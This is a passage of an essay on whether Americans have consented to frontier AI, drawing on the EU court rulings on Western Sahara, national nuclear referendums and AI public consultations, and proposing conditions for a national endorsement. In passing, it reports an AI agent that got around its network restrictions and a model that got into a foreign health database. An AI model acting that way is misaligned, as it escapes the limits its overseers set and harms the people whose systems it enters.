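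### Asking the wrong people in Western Sahara

In Western Sahara, even who belongs to the people is disputed. Spain withdrew in 1976, and Morocco has since taken control of most of the territory. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence, holds the rest, and the United Nations still lists Western Sahara as a non-self-governing territory. Many Sahrawis fled the fighting in the 1970s, and the United Nations estimated in 2018 that more than 170,000 refugees were living in camps near Tindouf, Algeria.

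In 1991 the two sides accepted a ceasefire and a United Nations plan for a referendum between independence and integration with Morocco. The referendum never took place, mainly because they could not agree on who should vote, which would have largely decided the result. By the end of 1999 United Nations officials had interviewed nearly 200,000 applicants and accepted about 86,000. Morocco had sponsored many of those they rejected, and well over 100,000 people then appealed.

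The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same question in 2016, when it ruled that a farm trade agreement between the EU and Morocco did not cover Western Sahara because the people of the territory were a third party and had not consented. The EU and Morocco then amended the agreement to cover the territory expressly, and made a new fisheries agreement that included its waters. Before the agreements were concluded, the European Commission consulted local officials, businesses and associations, and reported that most participants were in favour. Polisario refused to take part and sued.

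On 4 October 2024 the Court upheld earlier rulings that had annulled the EU's approval of both agreements. Its main reason was that the Commission had consulted the inhabitants of the territory, whether or not they belonged to the people of Western Sahara. A large part of that people lived outside the territory, and many of the inhabitants had moved there from Morocco. The inhabitants supported the agreements and may have benefited from the tariff cuts, but they could not consent on behalf of the people of Western Sahara.

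Even if the Commission had asked the right people, its consultation would have had another weakness, because a consultation collects opinions and leaves the decision with whoever is asking. A people can stop an agreement by withholding consent that the law requires, but saying no in a consultation may not stop anything. Anthropic's 2023 exercise with a representative sample of Americans was also a consultation, though it avoided the Commission's mistake of asking the wrong people. A company that surveyed its own customers, many of them foreigners, would repeat that mistake.

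### When the Court would presume consent

The Court held that a people's consent to an agreement about its territory need not be explicit. Consent may be presumed if the agreement places no obligation on that people and gives it a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit from the use of the territory's resources. The benefit must be proportionate to how much of those resources others use, and the agreement must provide for regular checks that the people actually receives it. Opposition from a movement that calls itself the people's representative is not enough to rebut the presumption, but legitimate representatives can rebut it by showing that the benefit or the checks fall short. The amended trade agreement failed because it plainly gave the people of Western Sahara no such benefit.

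This ruling is the most useful one for a defender of AI development, though it conflicts with Wenar, who would not let a seller infer permission from the owner's interest. The defender could say that AI development places no legal obligation on Americans and brings them large benefits, so one may presume their consent too. The defender would then have to identify the benefit and show that it is proportionate and that somebody regularly checks whether the public receives it. Shareholders' gains and Maria's enjoyment of her chatbot would hardly be enough. The defender would also have to account for the risk of catastrophe, which the Court's formula leaves out because a tariff on tomatoes poses no such risk to the people who grow them.

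A more basic difficulty is that the Court was writing about a people that has no government over its own territory and lives partly in exile, so nobody could simply ask it to approve the agreement. Doctors similarly presume an unconscious patient's consent to emergency treatment because they cannot ask her, but they do ask a patient who is awake. Americans have a legislature and fifty states that hold elections, so anyone who presumes their consent to frontier AI has to explain why nobody asked them.

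The Court left the tariff arrangement in force for twelve months. In a separate judgment the same day, it held that melons and tomatoes from the territory must carry Western Sahara, not Morocco, as their origin. In September 2025 the Commission negotiated another amendment with Morocco in a few weeks, and it took effect provisionally on 3 October, the day before the deadline. The amendment again extends the lower tariffs to the territory. To meet the Court's test, it promises European money for projects there and aid for the refugees in the camps. It also labels the produce with the names of two Moroccan administrative regions. In November 2025 an objection to the labelling rules fell one vote short of the majority it needed in the European Parliament. Polisario, which had not been part of the negotiations, said it would go back to court.

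On 31 October 2025 the United Nations Security Council backed talks based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, by eleven votes to none, with three abstentions and Algeria not voting. The two parties that wanted the new trade agreement defined its benefit to the people, decided that benefit was sufficient and put it into effect without the people agreeing to it, though supporters can argue that the agreement at least contains the benefits the Court asked for. A rule that presumes consent is easy to abuse when the party that needs the consent also decides whether the rule's conditions are met. AI companies that judged their own contribution to the public good would be open to the same suspicion.

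### Five national votes on nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI than oil or tomatoes are, because voters were deciding whether to accept a danger. Five national votes in four countries are useful for the comparison.

| Vote | What voters decided | Turnout | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Whether a law allowing the new Zwentendorf plant to start should take effect | 64% | 50.5% against | Parliament banned nuclear power that December |
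| Sweden, 23 March 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans to follow | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% for Lines 1, 2 and 3 | Parliament set 2010 as the end date and later dropped it |
| Italy, 8–9 November 1987 | Whether to repeal three legal provisions that helped nuclear power | 65% | 72% to 81% for repeal | The government closed the last plants by 1990 |
| Italy, 12–13 June 2011 | Whether to repeal the law that allowed new plants | 55% | 94% for repeal | The government gave up its nuclear programme |
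| Kazakhstan, 6 October 2024 | Whether they agreed with building a nuclear power plant | 64% | 71% in favour | The government chose the Russian state company Rosatom in June 2025 |

The Austrian vote is the most convincing. Voters decided on one specific law about one finished plant, and the result bound the government. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant to open, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably led some of his opponents to vote against him rather than the reactor. He lost by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. He stayed in office and his party won the next election, but the narrow result stood and the plant never started, even though the country had already paid for it. In 1999 parliament put the ban on nuclear power into a constitutional law.

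Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, voted about 84% against the country's nuclear project, and without its votes the result would have gone the other way. People there had spent years protesting against a reactor that Switzerland planned just across the Rhine at Rüthi, and that experience seems to have helped decide the Austrian vote.

Sweden's referendum on nuclear power shows how much depends on the choices that voters get. Soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Sweden's parliament agreed to hold the vote. All three options on the ballot, called Lines 1, 2 and 3, ended in a phase-out. Lines 1 and 2 would first have let Sweden double its operating reactors from six to twelve and then close them as its need for electricity allowed. The main difference was that Line 2 also called for public ownership of important power plants. Line 3 would have stopped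 the expansion and closed the six reactors within ten years.

A Swede who wanted to keep nuclear power indefinitely could choose only the slower exit or a blank ballot. The 58% who voted for Line 1 or Line 2 may therefore have included both people who wanted the reactors to close eventually and people who hoped they never would. The vote was advisory, and parliament chose the 2010 deadline. Sweden closed only two reactors before that date, and in 2010 its parliament voted to allow replacements for old ones. Six reactors still run. Politicians on both sides have claimed to be respecting the result, but it cannot settle which side is right. A referendum on AI that offered only three speeds of regulation, or only three speeds of acceleration, would be similarly hard to interpret because voters could not choose to reject the policy itself.

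Italian law lets 500,000 voters force a referendum on repealing an existing statute, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. In 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians repealed a power to override local authorities when choosing nuclear sites, payments to towns that accepted power stations, and the state electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. Voters were not asked whether to close the existing plants. The government closed them anyway, which fairly reflected the public mood but went beyond what people had voted on. It had inferred a larger decision from a smaller one, and critics of AI may be tempted to do the same with the data-centre votes.

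The second Italian vote came three months after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Silvio Berlusconi's government, which wanted new reactors, suspended its programme before the vote, and Berlusconi said he hoped opinion would calm down and allow a return to it. Italy's highest court of appeal applied the referendum question to the amended law, so the vote went ahead. A group of Italian citizens could start a binding vote that the government opposed and could not call off, which American voters cannot do on AI.

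Voters may judge a technology poorly just after an accident, and fear probably raised both the turnout and the majority in Italy's 2011 referendum. But voters also learn about the risk from an accident, and those who hear about nuclear power only from its builders are hardly better informed. The more useful safeguard is the chance to decide again. In 2012 the Italian Constitutional Court held, in a case about another of the 2011 votes, that parliament could not bring back what voters had just repealed unless circumstances had changed. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government proposed a new law to permit modern reactors, arguing in effect that the technology had changed. Italians can put that question to another referendum.

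Kazakhstan's vote is the least convincing of the five, although it had a clear question, a respectable turnout and a large majority. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the referendum, and his government campaigned for the nuclear plant. Opponents could not get permission for rallies, and police detained several activists in the days before the vote. Many Kazakhs had strong reasons to be wary, since the Soviet Union exploded more than 450 nuclear devices at its test site near Semipalatinsk. In Almaty, the largest city, only about a quarter of voters took part.

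Some of the support was probably sincere, because the country has faced electricity shortages and the government promised cheap, reliable power. But nobody can tell how many of the 71% who voted yes would have done so after a free campaign, and the Ipsos figures from China have the same problem. The ballot also did not name the company that would build the plant. Russian involvement was among the opponents' main objections, and eight months later Tokayev's government announced that it had chosen Rosatom. At most, Kazakhs authorised a power plant, and the government decided whom to depend on for it.

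These votes suggest that turnout and the size of the majority are weak evidence of whether a people chose. Kazakhstan had about the same turnout as Austria and a far larger margin. The Austrian result is more credible because the proposal was specific, opponents could campaign, the government could lose, and it accepted the result when it lost.

### What the neighbours could still say

None of these votes ended objections from people across the border. Sweden's Barsebäck plant stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Danes had no vote in the 1980 referendum, and Danish governments pressed Sweden for years to close the plant. Sweden shut its two reactors in 1999 and 2005. The Danes' position was much like that of the Australian minister, except that Sweden could point to a national vote in which three-quarters of its electorate had taken part. Since that vote did not end the dispute, a defender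 of AI should not expect a weaker claim to popular consent to end objections from abroad.

After giving up its own nuclear plant, Austria objected for decades to Temelín, a Czech plant some 50 kilometres north of the border. Protesters blocked border crossings when the plant started up in 2000, and that December the two governments agreed to exchange information and take extra safety measures. Austria also went to the EU's courts to challenge British subsidies for a nuclear plant at Hinkley Point in Somerset. In 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed the case, holding that EU law leaves each member state free to choose nuclear power.

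Neighbouring countries have a right to be consulted about a nuclear plant, but they cannot veto it. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project such as a reactor must notify the states that the project could seriously affect, share an environmental assessment with them, consult them and take their comments into account. It may then build. Kazakhstan is a party to the convention, so it owes its neighbours these steps regardless of how its own citizens voted. In 2019 the parties to the convention found that Belarus had broken these rules when it planned the Ostrovets plant, near the Lithuanian border and about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. No similar treaty obliges the United States to send Australia an assessment before an American company trains a model.

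### Why AI is harder to put to a people

Austrians voting on Zwentendorf could visit the plant, read about its design and expect it to be much the same ten years later. A vote on a frontier model would be out of date almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor within a month, and a referendum approving the first would not have covered the second. A credible decision about AI would have to cover a range of systems and say when companies must seek approval again. Sweden's experience with its 2010 deadline suggests that even a promise about twelve known reactors may not hold for thirty years.

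Oil is also a poor model because of who owns it. Wenar can put the burden of proof on the seller because the oil belongs to the people before anyone sells it, but AI companies own their models. Even if training on ordinary people's writing gave the writers a claim to part-ownership, it would not make the models American property, because the writers come from all over the world. Danger is a better argument for a public decision, as it is for nuclear power. American utilities need a federal licence to run reactors they own, and the licence does not make those reactors public property.

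Territory also matters much less for AI. Western Sahara's farmland and fishing grounds are in a known place, and a people can keep such places out of an agreement by refusing it. When Austria voted no in 1978, the Zwentendorf plant stayed shut, and the remaining danger came from foreign plants in known locations. A people that voted against training frontier models could stop the companies on its own soil, but it could still face a foreign model that reaches its hospitals over the internet. Voters would have to weigh how much their refusal would achieve, which Austrians could mostly ignore and which would be hard to explain on a ballot paper. Supporters of rapid development use the limited effect of a national refusal as an argument for winning the race, and opponents use it as an argument for an international agreement.

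## What a national endorsement of frontier AI would require

For a nation to endorse frontier AI, it must meet the minimum conditions for acting as a people and also decide in favor of a specific course. Someone defending frontier AI as a people's own choice would hardly need the arguments from free enterprise, silence or presidential support if they could point to such a decision.

### Seven conditions

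I would expect a national decision on frontier AI to count as an endorsement only if it had all of the following:

1. A specific question, which states the capabilities and the level of risk that people are accepting.
2. Independent information, including what the companies know.
3. Real alternatives, among them slowing down and stopping.
4. Freedom from dominance by interested money.
5. Inclusion of the whole people on equal terms.
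6. Binding effect on the companies.
7. The power to revoke.

Wenar's conditions for oil sales are similar, but they describe when citizens are able to authorise something, while these seven conditions describe when citizens have authorised it. In a hypothetical national vote that meets all seven, voters approve a law that lets companies train and release models up to a stated level of ability for three years, provided that government inspectors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000. Changing one feature of this vote at a time shows what each condition adds.

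A ballot question on frontier AI would have to state the risk of a model as well as its abilities, because the same voter may accept a powerful hacking model at a risk of one in 10,000 and refuse it at one in a hundred. If the ballot asked only whether the United States should lead the world in safe AI, most people would probably vote yes, and a company could cite the result for any model it liked. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, and experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI range from well under 1% to more than half. But a stated limit would at least give inspectors a standard to apply.

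Suppose OpenAI had kept quiet until the polls closed about the agent that got around its network restrictions in September. Voters would have been like patients who sign a consent form without hearing that the surgeon lost two of her last ten patients. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) say that people need access to independent information, the ability to organise and a separation of powers in order to challenge corporate decisions about AI.

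The options on the ballot matter as much as the facts. If the only alternative to the licensing law were no federal rules, people who wanted a halt would vote for the law as the lesser evil. A landslide would then show that voters dislike having no rules, which the polls already suggest.

In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with 59% of the vote. Some of those voters would have supported it anyway, but nobody can say how many. A vote on AI with such unequal spending would leave the same doubt about how much of the support was due to the campaign, even if the vote were otherwise properly run.

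Inclusion can also be the only requirement that fails. In November 1957 about three-quarters of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article that gave the federal government authority over atomic energy. The result was binding and a later vote could have reversed it, but Swiss women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971. An AI vote held only in California would leave out most of the Americans who bear the risk. It would also leave out Australians, but their exclusion is a problem for the scope premise and doesn't make a decision any less American.

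A vote that meets every other condition may still change nothing if its result doesn't bind the companies. In 2012 Facebook asked its users to vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if 30% of them took part. About 669,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten against the changes, but the threshold was roughly 300 million. The company made the changes and abolished the voting system. An advisory national vote on AI would be more serious, but the companies would be just as free to ignore it.

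Finally, some permissions are impossible to take back. If the law let companies publish a model's weights, anyone could copy them, and no later vote could recall the copies. A promise to compensate companies for lost investment would make permission almost as hard to withdraw, since Anthropic alone may have committed up to $517 billion to computing. Revocation can't undo a catastrophe either, which is another reason to state the risk in the question.

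### What each instrument can supply

A statute is the obvious way for the United States to endorse frontier AI, because it binds companies and a later Congress can repeal it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress chose both to have a private nuclear industry and to limit it, by letting companies own reactors only under a federal licence. No federal law does this for AI. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would be a start, but it would apply only when a catastrophe was imminent. The weakness of any statute is that the legislators who write it have to raise campaign money, and they saw in 2026 how much AI companies and their investors can spend on elections.

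A referendum would include every voter, but the US Constitution does not provide for a national one. Americans have considered national votes on at least one great danger, war. Louis Ludlow, a congressman from Indiana, proposed a constitutional amendment requiring a national vote before the country could go to war, unless an enemy had attacked it. In January 1938 the House voted 209 to 188 against bringing the proposal to the floor. A referendum is also a poor way to inform people, since most would hear about the question mainly from the campaigns.

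Citizens' assemblies are better at that. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual method, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population and then hold a lottery among those who accept. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such bodies a permanent part of city government. Members hear from experts on several sides, have time to change their minds and do not need campaign donations. But they have no authority of their own, because nobody elected them.

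Ireland dealt with this by taking a citizens' assembly's proposals to parliament and then putting the question to voters. Before the 2018 abortion referendum, 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the subject and recommended a change. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals, and before the vote the government published the law it intended to pass. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention without filtering them, but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

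Ireland has not yet held a citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended one in December 2025 as one of 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when its vice-chair was still urging the government to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

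An election fought on AI would be the weakest of the four, even if the parties talked about nothing else. Canada's 1988 election was close to a single-issue vote on a free trade agreement with the United States. The Progressive Conservatives, who had negotiated the agreement, won 169 of 295 seats with 43% of the vote, while the two main parties that opposed it won 52% between them. The agreement legitimately took effect six weeks later, but it would be odd to say that the voters had endorsed it.

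The government could also use its purchasing power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions" like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, and federal agencies would buy only models that follow one of them. Laboratories could refuse and give up the contracts. The council would influence what the models are like but have no say in whether a company trains a more dangerous one, so even a very good council would not strengthen the authorship premise.

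### Strong public buy-in

The best-known proposal to make development wait for public approval came from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

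Under the free-enterprise argument, companies may go ahead until the people stop them. The statement reverses this, so companies would need the people's approval first. They could still train frontier models without it, as long as none threatened to become superintelligent.

The statement doesn't say which public has to agree, how strongly, or who decides that it has. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange about this kind of vagueness. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that any practical version of the ban would be unpleasant to sign because enforcing it would require a powerful global body. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier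 to enforce. Tegmark is right that people can demand a ban before its terms are defined, but someone eventually has to define them.

The institute's own poll isn't a good model for measuring buy-in. It found that 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety and that 5% supported the current unregulated course. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent, including anyone with no opinion. By the same arithmetic, a company could claim 95% buy-in if only 5% favoured a permanent ban.

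"Buy-in" also suggests a sales campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and signed the statement, remembers people there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Successful advertising would raise approval in the polls, so any measure of buy-in has to show whether people have heard the other side.

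A country could measure public support for a frontier AI system in three stages, once scientists agreed that the system was safe. First, a random sample of citizens would hear the evidence for and against it, and researchers would record their opinions before and after. Pollsters would then put the same choice to the general public, with stopping as one of the answers. If both groups were in favour, the legislature or the voters would decide, perhaps with a 60% majority in two votes a year apart. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, but requiring a second vote makes the result less likely to depend on one week's news.

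### What consultations have changed

Companies sometimes say they are "democratising AI" when they make it widely available. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, compare this to a 1950s toy laboratory that came with real uranium. Any family could buy one, but the public had never decided together whether families should have one.

Some governments and companies have gone further and asked people what they think. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade such exercises by how much power they move away from whoever would otherwise decide alone:

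- Level 0: the company or government decides by itself.
- Level 1: a democratic process informs its decision.
- Level 2: the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules it set in advance.
- Level 3: the authority cannot veto the result.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when some condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model.
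- Level 5: the public also controls when and how the processes run.

Endorsement would need at least Level 3, because the result has to bind the companies. The framework grades quality separately, since a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people could be worse than none. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, whose forums the paper puts at Level 1. The table uses the paper's grades for Meta and Anthropic and applies the paper's definitions to the other exercises.

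| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers asked | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US call for comment, 2024 | 326 commenters, mostly individuals | How to treat models whose weights anyone can download | Officials showed little sign of using the comments | 1 at most |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups | How developers should meet duties already in the AI Act | Independent experts revised several drafts, and companies chose whether to sign | 1 at most |
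| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which principles a chatbot should follow | A research model, and one clause used to train a released model | 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams with OpenAI grants | How to gather public views on the behaviour of AI | Advice to OpenAI | 1 at most |
| Meta's Community Forums, from 2023 | Samples of the public in several countries | How chatbots and agents should treat users | Meta could draw on the answers | 1 |
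| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | What society and politicians should do about AI | Twenty proposals that nobody had promised to adopt | 1 at most |

The organisers of these exercises never asked whether anyone should build more capable systems. In October 2024, participants discussed how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a later forum of 503 people in India and the United States, held with companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. One guiding question was where users see the most value in agents. The answers are useful to a company, but Cohen and Suzor warn that firms may, intentionally or not, leave out contentious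 matters and limit the options to those least disruptive to their business.

The calls for comment reached very few people. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares the American call with similar ones in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and Colombia, which drew 73. The American call drew about one comment per million people, and the Australian call about 19. The paper concludes that none of the three governments advertised its call widely and that officials did not seem responsive to the comments. In 2025 a broader American call for comment on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 responses, but anyone can organise a letter-writing campaign, so the number is weak evidence of what Americans as a whole think.

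The European code of practice had more influence on the companies. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it for the Commission's AI Office, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Participants could comment on every draft, but the chairs decided what to do with the comments. Most participants represented an organisation, such as a laboratory or a consumer group, and none had a mandate from the general public.

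Anthropic's staff removed duplicates from the public's principles and reworded some of them. Ovadya and colleagues note that the process might have reached Level 2 if the company had fixed the criteria for these changes beforehand. A commitment to adopt the result could have made it Level 3, but some of the contributions suggest that such a commitment could have been unwise. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, quotes "AI should be more convenient" from the list and blames the organisers for telling participants too little about how language models work. It also objects that OpenAI's programme took the existence of such systems for granted, and that the programme's results had no connection to the company's release decisions.

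Meta has been vague about what its forums can change. Democracy Technologies quotes Kris Rose, then at Meta, as saying that the company was still working out how to use such contributions, though its commitment was "very real". By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues put this power at Level 4, although the board's members are experts and not a representative sample. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that AI companies could give an outside body a "golden share", with the right to stop certain violations of the company's mission. No frontier company has given randomly chosen citizens that kind of power over a release.

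The Swiss assembly was the most careful of the six. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers at a technical university in Lausanne wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The volunteers were somewhat better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, so the organisers drew 40 people by a weighted lottery, which partly corrected the difference.

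The 40 participants asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs, a label for human-made work, legislation with an independent audit body, and limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own. On average, they viewed AI more favourably by the end, and they rated the organisers highly for neutrality. However, an EPFL professor gave the opening presentation, which covered Swiss AI projects, and one of their proposals was lasting funding for EPFL and for Apertus, the AI model it helped to build. The participants may well have thought this a good use of public money, but a developer of AI should not host an assembly on frontier AI.

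Other efforts are larger or more recent, but they are also only advisory. About 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after a three-month panel in which AI was one topic among many (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). In May 2026, California opened its online forum to all residents to hear their views on AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Live discussions with a smaller representative group were planned for later in the year (Digital Watch, *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*, 2026).

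Public demand for citizens' assemblies on AI is hard to judge. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a standing assembly in Britain. A petition to oblige the government to enact an AI assembly's recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Few people may have heard of the petition, but the low count is some evidence against the claim that the public is demanding assemblies.

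### The United States, the European Union and China

None of the three has endorsed frontier AI by this standard, though they fall short in different places.

| Condition | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | No federal decision on capabilities or risk | Partly: duties for the largest models, but no agreed level of risk | Partly: official goals for the industry, but no agreed level of risk |
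| Independent information | Partly: a free press, but no federal duty to report incidents | Partly: developers report serious incidents to regulators, not to the public | No: the state can demand information, and censors what citizens read |
| Real alternatives | Open debate, but no vote on slowing or stopping | Lawmakers could reject or tighten the rules, but a halt was never a serious option | No public option to slow or stop |
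| Freedom from interested money | Weak | Partly: companies lobbied heavily | Firms can't fund election campaigns, but the state itself has an interest in the industry |
| Inclusion | Everyone can vote for Congress, which has not decided | Elected members and governments voted on the law | No competitive national elections |
| Binding effect | No, apart from state laws | Yes for models on the EU market, but not for all training abroad | Yes |
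| Power to revoke | Yes, if Congress can agree | Yes, through the same slow procedure | The leadership can reverse course, but citizens cannot make it do so |

Europe has come closest to a positive decision. In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member governments adopted it that May. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Members of the Parliament considered these models specifically. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation.

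But the Act mostly sets the conditions on which Europeans buy AI built elsewhere. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer, but the leading models come from the United States and China. The European Union can keep an American model off its market, but it cannot stop the developer from training it in California. So it can reasonably claim to have chosen its rules for selling AI, but it can hardly claim to have chosen the pace of development. It seldom needs the sovereignty defence, since few people abroad complain about European frontier models.

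China meets the binding condition best. In November 2020 its regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin. They could surely stop a training run as well. The state also adopted a plan in 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a more explicit national decision than anything Congress has passed.

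Chinese officials sometimes listen to public comments. In April 2023 the internet regulator gave the public a month to comment on draft rules for generative AI, and the final rules in July were noticeably lighter. That might count as Level 1, although companies probably had more influence than ordinary citizens. But nobody could lawfully have formed a party to campaign against the 2017 plan. The Chinese state chose this course, but its own restrictions make it almost impossible to find out whether the people did.

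### Whether any technology could pass

One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press", had ever met conditions like those in the superintelligence statement. The same question applies to the seven conditions, and most technologies would fail them. As with cars, that matters only when someone cites the nation's choice as an answer to outsiders.

Some decisions about technology have come close to meeting these requirements. In June 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified crops. In November 2004 a similar majority approved a law that allowed research on stem cells from surplus embryos but banned creating embryos for research. A year later 56% voted for a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops. The questions were specific and the results binding, and voters who had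 refused one ban accepted a narrower one when asked again. Campaign money was the weak point, at least in 1998, when the pharmaceutical industry spent heavily against the ban.

It would be unreasonable to expect the same of the United States, because the Swiss vote on national questions several times a year and Americans never do. A critic who insisted on all seven conditions would be setting a test he knew Americans could not currently pass. That is a reason to look for a more modest standard, but not to pretend that Americans have met all seven conditions.

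### Whether the public can judge

Estimating a technical risk is a different task from deciding whether to accept it. Many people doubt that ordinary citizens can judge such risks, and a random sample of Americans indeed can't estimate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. But pilots know more than passengers about the danger of flying in a storm, and that doesn't entitle the airline to decide for passengers how much danger they will put up with. Requiring technical expertise would also rule out Congress, since few of its members have any technical training. It would leave the decision with company staff, who know most about the models and also own shares.

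The Swiss results can support either side. After four days, 40 people with no special background produced sensible and fairly detailed proposals. But none of the 20 proposals set a limit on how capable a model may be, even though 63% of respondents to the survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly had an open remit, and its members mostly turned to jobs, schools and copyright, which they knew about. An assembly on frontier AI would need a narrower question and expert witnesses who disagree.

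The Odyssean Institute reports a different worry from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks that public participation in AI takes a lot of resources and is the wrong kind of response, and that it would be better to make ordinary government more democratic. That seems right for most decisions about AI, such as setting the rules for a tax office chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues give a reasonable test for the exceptions. The case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision harms third parties, when the people affected can't easily opt out, and when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before its release.

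### A weaker standard

A weaker standard could drop the demand that money and inclusion be better than in other American laws, and would not require a ballot with every alternative on it. It would keep the four conditions that ordinary legislation can meet:

1. Congress passes a law that names the capabilities it is permitting and the risk it will tolerate.
2. Officials who do not work for the companies check the companies' tests and incident reports and publish the main findings.
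3. The law binds every developer, with a regulator that can stop a training run or a release.
4. The permission expires after two years unless Congress votes to renew it.

The expiry date matters most because the permission would end unless Congress renewed it, whereas at present the companies carry on when Congress does nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004. Before each renewal, a citizens' assembly could hear the evidence and make a recommendation, and Congress would have to vote on it. That would be more than Level 1 but still short of Level 2, because the recommendation would not take effect by default.

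A permission that expires every two years would make it harder for companies to plan, and a deadlock in Congress over something unrelated could shut down useful work. Congress might also renew the permission without much thought, as it does with many expiring laws. The result would not be a full endorsement, since campaign money would still be involved and many voters would have paid no attention.

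It would, however, be enough to support a limited form of the authorship premise. Washington could tell the Australian minister that Congress had considered systems like the one that got into the health database, had permitted them on stated conditions, and would have to decide again by a certain date. The minister might still object that Americans had no right to accept that risk for Australians, but he would know when they had accepted it for themselves.

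## Who may judge that a people has not chosen, and what follows

Until Congress passes such a law, Washington can still tell the Australian minister that it is not for him to judge whether Americans have chosen their AI policy. A government speaks for its people in dealings with other countries, and on this view foreigners should not question whether the people agree with it. The reply has some force, because powerful countries have often claimed to know what other peoples want. In March 2003, days before American troops invaded Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet them as liberators.

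### Walzer's presumption of fit

The American political theorist Michael Walzer is the best-known defender of this restraint. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a state may almost never invade another, even to overthrow a tyrant, and four critics accused him of protecting states at the expense of the people who live in them. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) he answered that foreigners must presume a "fit" between a political community and its government. They should treat the state as a people governed according to its own traditions rather than as rulers acting for themselves.

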